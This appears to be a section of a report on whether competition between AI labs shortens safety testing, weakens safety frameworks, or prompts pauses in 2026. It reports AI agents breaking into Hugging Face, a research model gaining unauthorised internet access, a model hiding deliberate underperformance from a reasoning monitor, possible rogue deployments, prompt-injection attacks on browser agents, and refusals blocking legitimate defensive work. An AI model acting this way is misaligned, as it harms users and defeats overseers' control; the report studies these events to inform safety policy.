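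Pressure to launch may have shortened AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released minutes before OpenAI released a model, but the timing alone doesn't show this. Anthropic had also given AISI little time to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months earlier, and called this "fairly short notice".

Most of the periods in the table are shorter than the European Union recommends. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of serious risks. METR received GPT-5 20 business days before its release, but spent three weeks evaluating it.

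### Late, thin and missing system cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its system card about three weeks later. Google said that it had already tested the model and that the first release was experimental. Critics complained that the card contained little detail. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

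A similar dispute followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. The system card covered only Thinking, as Mahajan and a co-author pointed out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. They had noticed the problem after accidentally spending $6,000 testing GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary GPT-5.2 on biology questions. Pro did noticeably better, but it had no system card either.

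In a later correction, the two said that Pro is probably the same model with extra software that runs it several times and picks the best answer. If so, tests of Thinking cover much of the risk, but not necessarily all of it. OpenAI had tested GPT-5's Pro version separately on biology because the extra computing could improve its results and the model was already close to a danger threshold. OpenAI has also released Pro versions without their own cards since at least o3-pro in 2025. This looks more like a standing policy than a response to one rival's launch.

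A published card can also leave out important tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic ran controlled trials to see whether Claude Opus 4.6 helped people with dangerous biology, but did not repeat them for Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not mentioned such a trial since GPT-5. These trials are slow, so they are hard to fit between models released two months apart. But Anthropic also had less reason to run a new trial for Opus 4.7, because it considered the model less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already tested.

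None of the nine companies in the institute's 2026 index described an independent review of the dangerous-capability tests it ran on its latest flagship model. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but readers can easily check this finding against the companies' model cards.

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's card on the day it released the model, then revised the card several times. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had set up the test wrongly. The card's public list of changes makes such errors easier to find, and also shows that a lab can publish a card on time before checking everything in it.

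Labs now have another reason to publish on time, because California requires large developers to release a transparency report before or at the same time as a new frontier model. Developers must state in the report how far outside evaluators were involved.

### How more products add to the work

Each product built on a model can fail in its own way. A browser agent reads pages written by strangers. Someone can hide instructions in a page, such as telling the agent to send them the user's emails. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A video app can produce a convincing film of a real person doing something they never did. A health assistant can tell someone with a heart attack to wait until morning, or reveal a user's medical records.

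Safety testing grows quickly as a lab adds models and products, because the lab may need to test each model in each product. Three models and four products make 12 combinations. A fifth product adds three more, and a fourth model then adds five. The lab can skip some tests if products share safeguards, but it first has to know that those safeguards work in the new setting.

Astra's system card covers many such settings. OpenAI tested how the model handled images, web browsing, office software and connected services, and ran separate tests for users under 18. On 29 September, it added an appendix for dots, its always-on assistants. OpenAI said dots use existing abilities, but an assistant that works for days without supervision has more chances to make a mistake than a chatbot that answers one question.

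Improving one model can make several products safer at once. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, up from 96.23%, so its failure rate fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. That helps every product in which Astra reads outside text, although an attacker who can try thousands of times may still succeed.

A lab can also reduce the work of making its products safe for release by dropping one. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan for erotic chatbots after concerns from staff and investors, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Parekh's *AI*. OpenAI did this even though Grok, a competitor, already offered something similar.

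### What happened after Sora and Atlas came out

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025. Its rules banned videos of living public figures without their consent but allowed videos of historical figures. Users soon made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and on 16 October, at his estate's request, OpenAI stopped the app from depicting him. It also let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for those figures' likenesses to be blocked.

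More testing might not have prevented this, because OpenAI had deliberately allowed historical figures. It needed to consult the people affected, or release the app to fewer users first and see what those users made. A company trying to enter a market before its rivals has less time for both, but there is no direct evidence that competition led OpenAI to allow historical figures.

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser three weeks after Sora. The company said it had spent thousands of hours attacking the product before launch, focusing particularly on prompt injection. The next day, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that prompt injection remained unsolved. Within days, researchers at the security company NeuralTrust showed that Atlas could treat text disguised as a web address as a command from the user.

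OpenAI kept looking for weaknesses in Atlas after the launch. In December, it described an attack that its automated tester had found, in which a malicious email made the agent send a resignation letter instead of an out-of-office reply. OpenAI updated Atlas to resist this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, but said the problem would probably never be fully solved.

Atlas is better evidence than Sora that a lab may release a product with a serious known risk. OpenAI knew about prompt injection before the launch, and delaying a few more weeks would not have eliminated it. The company had to choose between limiting what the agent could do, waiting for a better defence, and accepting some risk. It wanted to compete with Chrome, which gave it more reason not to wait.

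Product failures can also hurt a company financially. SpaceX warned in its draft stock market filing that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexual images Grok had made of people without their consent, Transformer reported.

### Who oversees safety inside the labs

In May 2024, before it cut its product range in 2026, OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had seen the decisions from inside, but he publicly blamed OpenAI's priorities without saying that a particular rival had caused them. He soon joined Anthropic.

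When Altman handed over responsibility for safety and security in March 2026, the safety team joined Mark Chen's research organisation and the security team joined the organisation that expands OpenAI's computing capacity, according to a report in The Information quoted by Parekh. The effect on safety is unclear. Safety researchers may find problems sooner if they work closely with the people training a model, but a research chief who also has to deliver that model may be reluctant to delay it. OpenAI still introduced several stricter reviews for Astra within six months of the change.

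At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the executives responsible for beating competitors may also decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. The institute also found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could stop a release without needing senior executives' approval.

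The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But xAI didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey, so the company may have one that the institute doesn't know about.

### Whether competition is the cause

Better tools can shorten a test without making it worse. A lab can reuse its tests from the previous model and run thousands of automated attacks overnight. Safeguards have also improved while releases have been frequent. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that getting past one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort as getting past those of a model released six months earlier. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

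Newer models can be harder to test, which cancels out some of this gain. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it hides abilities in ordinary tests, but testers now have to spend time checking for this possibility.

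Some testing has also become continuous. If outside testers spent two weeks on each of nine launches in a year, they would test a lab's models for 18 weeks, about two-thirds of the six months reported for GPT-4. They would also know the models well by the ninth launch. Short, repeated tests work for small updates, but a model with a new and dangerous ability may still need more than two weeks.

METR has tried separating its reviews from launch dates. In November 2025, it planned to assess each company periodically instead of one model at a time (*Progress Report*, 2025). It published the first results in May 2026 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly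 start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it very hard to stop.

A company can't shorten this kind of review by bringing a launch forward. The review also covers models that staff already use but the public can't, which matters because outsiders finished testing GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI had deployed them widely among its staff. But METR's assessment covered only four weeks, so it can't replace tests of models finished later. The companies could also withdraw without METR telling the public, and could ask METR to remove private information. METR acknowledged sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not important to its conclusions, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies.

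The strongest evidence against a steady decline in safety review is the treatment of some 2026 models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company required its Astra model to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it widely. At release, OpenAI added monitoring of all the work Astra does with software tools, which uses significant compute, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI also slowed the release because Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. The public version refuses to write working attacks on software.

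Rivalry doesn't always lead to weaker review. OpenAI added precautions that took time and computing power in response to a serious incident and a very dangerous ability, even though competition with Anthropic and Google had not eased during those months.

Although OpenAI's internal review became stricter, outside testers were still short of time. AISI, one of the most experienced, tried to find out whether people could reliably monitor Astra's reasoning, but it couldn't complete the tests in which the model worked as an agent. It said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

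Showing that competition shortened a test would require comparing the testing time a lab had planned before a rival's launch with the time it gave testers afterwards. GPT-5.2 would be the best case to check, because Google's launch of Gemini 3 probably made OpenAI release it sooner, but Chen lists no testing period for GPT-5.2.

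## How written safety policies allow for what rivals do

A lab may be reluctant to follow the precautions in its safety framework once a competitor has released a similar model without them. The labs have written different rules for that situation.

| Company | Framework and date | If a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on four conditions |
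| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic has not promised to delay, but may choose to |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Google's use of its own precautions may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Meta's strictest limit covers only a model that would uniquely make a catastrophe possible |
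| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | xAI set fixed limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

The Google, Meta and xAI entries describe 2025 versions of the policies, which the companies may have revised since. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026, the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was the company's August risk report, so the page showed no change to the policy that autumn.

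Under Meta's wording, a competitor's release could put Meta's model below the limit without Meta changing any rule. If the competitor's model already gives attackers the same help, Meta's model no longer makes the catastrophe possible on its own.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that it would first have to meet four conditions:

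- confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; and
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The clause applies only after another developer has released its system, so OpenAI can't use it to justify going first. The public acknowledgement also gives critics a chance to object.

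The other conditions are looser. OpenAI judges for itself whether the risks have changed, and it gave no figure for what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. The last condition requires OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but not to stay close to its own earlier standard. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI normally required an 8, and a rival released a model with a 3. If OpenAI judged that the extra risk was small, it could drop to a 4 and still be more protective than the rival.

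OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. It promised to announce any adjustment, so any use that followed the clause's conditions would be public. Its best-known changes in 2026 made its safeguards stricter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after GPT-6 Astra came close to a critical level of cyber risk. New monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. The rewrite could also change the clause.

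Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. But OpenAI could also relax a rule without using the clause. In the same update, it stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and made them voluntary. This change did not depend on a rival's release, and the four conditions did not apply to it.

### Anthropic's earlier promise to stop

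Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Until February 2026, it promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptably low. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. The May 2025 edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* called it "a public commitment".

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the promise because of what competition might do later, before any rival had made the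 promise too hard to keep.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because it would then have had to add very costly safeguards or even pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if others didn't. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that moving from an unconditional promise to a conditional one was a massive change, and that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise from the start.

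The commenter's argument is stronger. To revise a promise, Anthropic has to get its board's approval and publish the new text, so outsiders can see the change, whereas a conditional promise can lapse without any revision.

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it was not a hurried response to one rival's launch.

### What Anthropic promises now

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic makes three promises.

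| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control | Yes, if necessary, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall precautions | Yes, if necessary, until it matches them |
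| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises requires a delay when a competitor has a comparable model with weaker safeguards, because Anthropic then isn't in the lead and its competitors aren't all careful. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but it hasn't promised to. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

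The first two promises also require good evidence about rivals, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. If it doesn't know how close or how careful a competitor is, it has neither clear evidence of a lead nor strong evidence of the competitor's care. Anthropic says it will use its best judgement, but read literally, the promises don't require it to delay when it is uncertain.

In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Anthropic's first promise similarly ends when a rival catches up, even if the rival did so by skipping precautions.

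However, Anthropic has made it harder to release a dangerous model on the grounds that rivals' models are just as bad. It uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the claim that its models add relatively little to the danger other AI systems already pose. If it relies partly on such a claim when the industry-wide risk is high, it must report how its models and precautions compare with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

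Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy ordinarily decide. If the claim plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, must both approve the report.

### Whether the promises apply yet

Anthropic's first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines by their effect on AI research. Its models meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also meet it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research, and further acceleration is likely.

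Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the pace, it would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner noted that a day earlier, the company had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. It is unclear whether the company now considers itself bound by the promises about competitors.

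Even if it does, they probably don't require a delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eight days after Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It would also need strong evidence that every such competitor was careful. Anthropic still postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, so a lab may wait even when its policy doesn't require it.

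Anthropic may have crossed the threshold earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had done so by 15 July. Zinner reported that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't yet crossed the threshold.

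Anthropic had revised the definition on 8 July. It clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI was speeding up research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed for other reasons. It said the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that this had been hard to define. The reason is plausible, but Anthropic may have been about to reach the limit it was changing.

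The November declaration fits the idea that a lab will more readily admit to crossing a threshold if the consequences are milder. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and a company that hides important facts from investors risks lawsuits.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The two differ most on AI that could automate research.

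Anthropic's own plan for such AI is mostly a list of tasks. The company will pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats. It will test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the findings, with review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic recommends that each lab in the industry show that nobody, including a group backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Each lab should also show that its own staff, up to the chief executive, couldn't use them to cause one. Because the recommendation calls for a demonstrated result, Anthropic could complete its own plan without showing that its models meet this standard.

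Anthropic's own plans are closer to its recommendations for the industry on less advanced dangers. It expects to meet its recommendation on known types of chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets, not firm commitments. One goal was to get past its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic assessed its own work, but the result suggests that a lab can do useful safety work without waiting for its rivals to match it.

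### The arguments for and against such clauses

Supporters of competitor clauses argue that a careful lab can do little good from outside the industry. If it stops while others continue, its customers will move to less careful companies. It may also lose the revenue, staff and advanced models it needs for safety research, and governments may take its advice less seriously.

This argument is much stronger for a lab that would have to leave the frontier than for one that would be a few weeks late. Anthropic's statements differ on how much a lab loses by falling behind. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin attributed the comment "you can't do safety from second place" to the company, in a list that Zvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can raise other labs' standards to some extent without leading. If he is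 right, a careful lab can accept some delay and keep some of that influence.

The main objection is that if every lab's promise depends on what the others do, no lab is bound by its own. Each lab also has to judge its rivals' safeguards from outside, and it has a financial reason to judge them inadequate. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring its trust's approval, but OpenAI's four conditions don't include an outside judge.

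Conditional promises can also encourage caution. If a lab promises to wait whatever happens, a rival can release first and face no competition for a while. Promising to be careful only when its rivals are gives each rival a reason to be careful too. Anthropic's second promise could work this way, but only if labs can convincingly show one another what precautions they take.

### Two reasonable rules that permit a dangerous release

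Suppose two labs each finish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and complete safeguards would take another three months. Each lab's rule is to wait for the safeguards unless the other lab has released, or is about to release, its own model without them. The table gives invented numbers for the chance of a catastrophe during those three months.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases |
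|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | 0% | 10% |
| Lab A releases | 10% | 12% |

If Lab B is going to release its model anyway, Lab A would lose three months of sales by waiting and lower the risk only from 12% to 10%. Its exception is reasonable, and so is Lab B's. But each lab can see that the other has a finished model. If each expects the other to launch, both rules permit release, and the risk rises to 12%. Each lab can truthfully say that it added only 2 percentage points to the risk, although together they created all of it.

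Under the same rules, both labs would wait if each expected the other to wait. The outcome depends on what each lab believes about the other's plans, and labs usually keep their plans secret.

The wording of the exception can prevent the problem. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released its model. If both labs followed that rule, each would wait for the other unless a third company released a dangerous model. Both could then lower their safeguards towards that company's level, if they judged that this added little risk.

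Anthropic's promises depend partly on what competitors will soon develop. Suppose two labs adopted them and each expected the other to have a highly capable model soon. The first promise wouldn't apply because neither lab would have a clear lead, and the second wouldn't apply without strong evidence about the other lab's precautions. Both labs could then release their models without breaking a promise in the appendix.

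### Whether labs also compete to be safer

Amodei argues that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls this a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. His second essay describes how it works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

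This is plausible, because labs compete hard for researchers. But Amodei didn't name the practices or the companies in this account, so outsiders can't check whether the companies changed anything. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi pointed out that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

A more serious difficulty, which Amodei acknowledges, is that a leading company can set a stronger example but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Zvi argues that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race on both capability and safety, which is a bad trade-off if even the best lab's precautions are inadequate.

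Safety frameworks are the clearest case of labs apparently copying each other. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Anthropic's policy pushed the other two to adopt similar ones, according to a Russian-language MarketNews summary of Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 of the policy. The dates are consistent with that, but governments were also pressing labs to publish such policies. Britain asked leading labs to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at the Seoul summit the following May.

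The basic design of these frameworks has survived. Labs still define dangerous capabilities, test for them and link them to safeguards, which is a relatively light burden. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did, potentially the heaviest burden in its framework, and gave competition as the reason. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made allowances for less careful rivals in their frameworks about a year earlier.

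The law now helps keep the frameworks in place. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Labs may copy weaker practices too. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate compliance framework. He considered it weaker than Anthropic's main policy because it had no binding rules on using models internally. OpenAI may have followed that example when it wrote its own separate document, but both companies had to respond to the same laws, so OpenAI might have written one anyway.

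Another possible case of copying is OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compared this to Anthropic's "constitution", a written set of principles for Claude. OpenAI also had its own reason to rewrite the document, because it was under scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It acknowledged that its models don't yet fully follow the new version, so it is too early to tell whether OpenAI will keep to the principles when they make a product less attractive.

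Anthropic's newest example is its commitment, made on its own in September 2026, to give independent evaluators employee-like access to the company. It has since begun working with them. Within weeks, according to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Other labs have had little time to show whether they will give evaluators the same access when a launch is at stake.

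## What happened when single labs delayed or paused

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back a model or stopped training while rivals kept launching, and each gave safety or security as the reason. This suggests that competition leaves labs some choice. The table lists these decisions, with a dash where there is no clear date or launch.

| What the lab held back | Trigger | How long | Rivals' launches in that time |
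|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: public release of Claude Mythos | The model's hacking ability | From April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI: some training of its newest models | Its models' break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Muse Glimmer (Meta) |
| OpenAI: parts of GPT-6 Astra | The break-in, then signs of critical hacking ability | Several weeks, until 3 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic); Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) |
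| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and some training | Claude models' access to outside systems during tests | Several weeks; longer for some training | Muse Glimmer (Meta) |
| Meta: a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | – | – |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days, until 1 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic); Gemini 4 Argon, limited access (Google) |
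| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google); Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic); Muse Ember (Meta) |
| Anthropic: pre-training of a new base model | Risk of theft | More than a month | – |
| Anthropic: general release of new advanced models | Safety | From 30 November | – |

Meta's delay is the least documented. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg mentioned it in September while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

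### Which pauses have ended

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. The pause lasted two weeks, and work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

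A spokesperson said Astra's delay was partly a result of the same pause (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). The two decisions overlap, so they are not independent evidence of how a lab behaves under competition.

OpenAI paused training after a research model reached the internet without permission on 20 September. The company set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It considered its protections sufficient but admitted that future models might find other gaps (Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026)).

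OpenAI confirmed on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). OpenAI's next Astra release, GPT-6.2, came seven weeks later.

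Anthropic's summer pauses had mostly ended by 31 August. Reuters reported that outside cybersecurity tests had resumed, although Gizmodo wrote that the company hadn't said in its post when they would resume. Most of the reinforcement learning had also resumed. Some high-risk training tasks were still on hold pending staff review or a better monitoring tool, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

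In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. A few days later, OpenAI announced a pause, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also halted some tests and training after the July incidents. This was compatible with its earlier statement, because it had stopped particular tests and training tasks, not work on whole models. But outsiders comparing the two labs in mid-August would have thought they differed more than they did.

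### Whether haste caused the incidents

The causes the two companies have named are technical. OpenAI had turned off its normal safeguards for the July test, and its monitoring at the time didn't cover all training and use of models with software tools. It attributed the September incident to a configuration error. An automatic shutdown also failed, and about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped.

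Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment for the three incidents it disclosed in July. It also said its checks before release had not revealed how badly its models might behave, and that it was removing training tasks that encouraged such behaviour.

Neither haste nor a rival's launch is among these causes. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no launch deadline. OpenAI may still have hurried its research to stay ahead.

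These accounts don't mention haste, but that is weak evidence that competition played no part, because a company investigating itself has little reason to blame its own hurry. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the independent investigators of the July incident, said they relied heavily on reading the agents' reasoning, Rediff reported. That can help explain what the agents did, but it can't show why managers hadn't extended the monitoring sooner.

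### How hard a test the pauses were

OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, about a third of the usual gap between its launches in 2026. During the pause, OpenAI still released models whose training was already far enough along. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out two days after the pause began, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, had both stopped some of their training in August, so neither had slowed down alone. Meta launched new open-weight models on 10 August (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*), but they threatened OpenAI's business sales less than a new flagship Claude model would have.

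OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its new flagship model, the day before a conference meant to impress developers. Google, Anthropic and Meta all launched models before its replacement was ready.

A lab may also have reasons other than safety to slow down. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists several that cynics might suggest, including a shortage of compute, a wish to control spending before a stock market listing, and an attempt to shut out competitors. A shortage of compute doesn't explain OpenAI's decisions well, because its new monitoring used extra compute. The spending explanation is harder to rule out, though a lab saves little money by leaving chips idle once it has paid for them.

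Competition for staff can also make labs more cautious. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders, including Johannes Heidecke, had already left. Freedman thought that how long such efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a lab to verify that its models behave as intended.

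### Selling part of a model

A lab that considers a model too dangerous for general release can still offer limited access to it, release a weakened version to the public, or sell a smaller model instead.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April and had opened it to more than 150 organisations by June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. OpenAI gave a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, access to Astra's full hacking abilities. It planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Google similarly restricted its Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber model.

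Limited access can bring in money as well as reduce risk. Forlini reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The customers who most need such a model may also be easier to vet than the general public. But OpenAI has a financial reason to admit more of them, and each new organisation adds to the risk that someone will misuse the model or steal access to it.

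The public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity work. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers high-risk.

OpenAI warned that its safeguard monitoring might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When it does, a ChatGPT or Codex user may have to approve an action before the model continues, while a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops. A company that runs thousands of such tasks overnight could find some unfinished in the morning.

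Anthropic's Claude models refused to help Hugging Face against OpenAI's agents in July, so Hugging Face turned to an open-weight Chinese model. A customer with an urgent problem can switch to a less cautious developer within minutes, so a lab that adopts strict safeguards alone is at a competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI filled the gap left by GPT-6.1 Astra with Sol, a smaller and cheaper model. It upgraded Sol to version 6.1 at the developer conference, the day after it confirmed that it was holding Astra back over concerns about the model (Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*).

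OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that the next generation's smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came within half a point of the flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and one coding test can't show how the two compare on harder work. But if a smaller model can do most paid coding almost as well, a lab can hold back its flagship and keep many of its sales.

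### What the delays cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's security changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of OpenAI's research tasks were still on hold on 18 August. The company didn't give a figure for the cost. At Anthropic, about 150 product engineers began working on security, reliability and privacy in early April, so they had less time for new features.

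Any harm from these delays and pauses is hard to see in the companies' sales. OpenAI's revenue rose by about 49% in the third quarter of 2026, which included both training pauses and Astra's delay. Its run rate was about $40 billion in August, according to TIME figures in eWeek, and close to $50 billion at the end of September. Astra also sold well to businesses soon after its launch, despite arriving a few weeks late.

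Third-quarter sales can't show the full cost of a training pause because they came from models OpenAI had already trained. A pause in August delays models that would have earned money months later.

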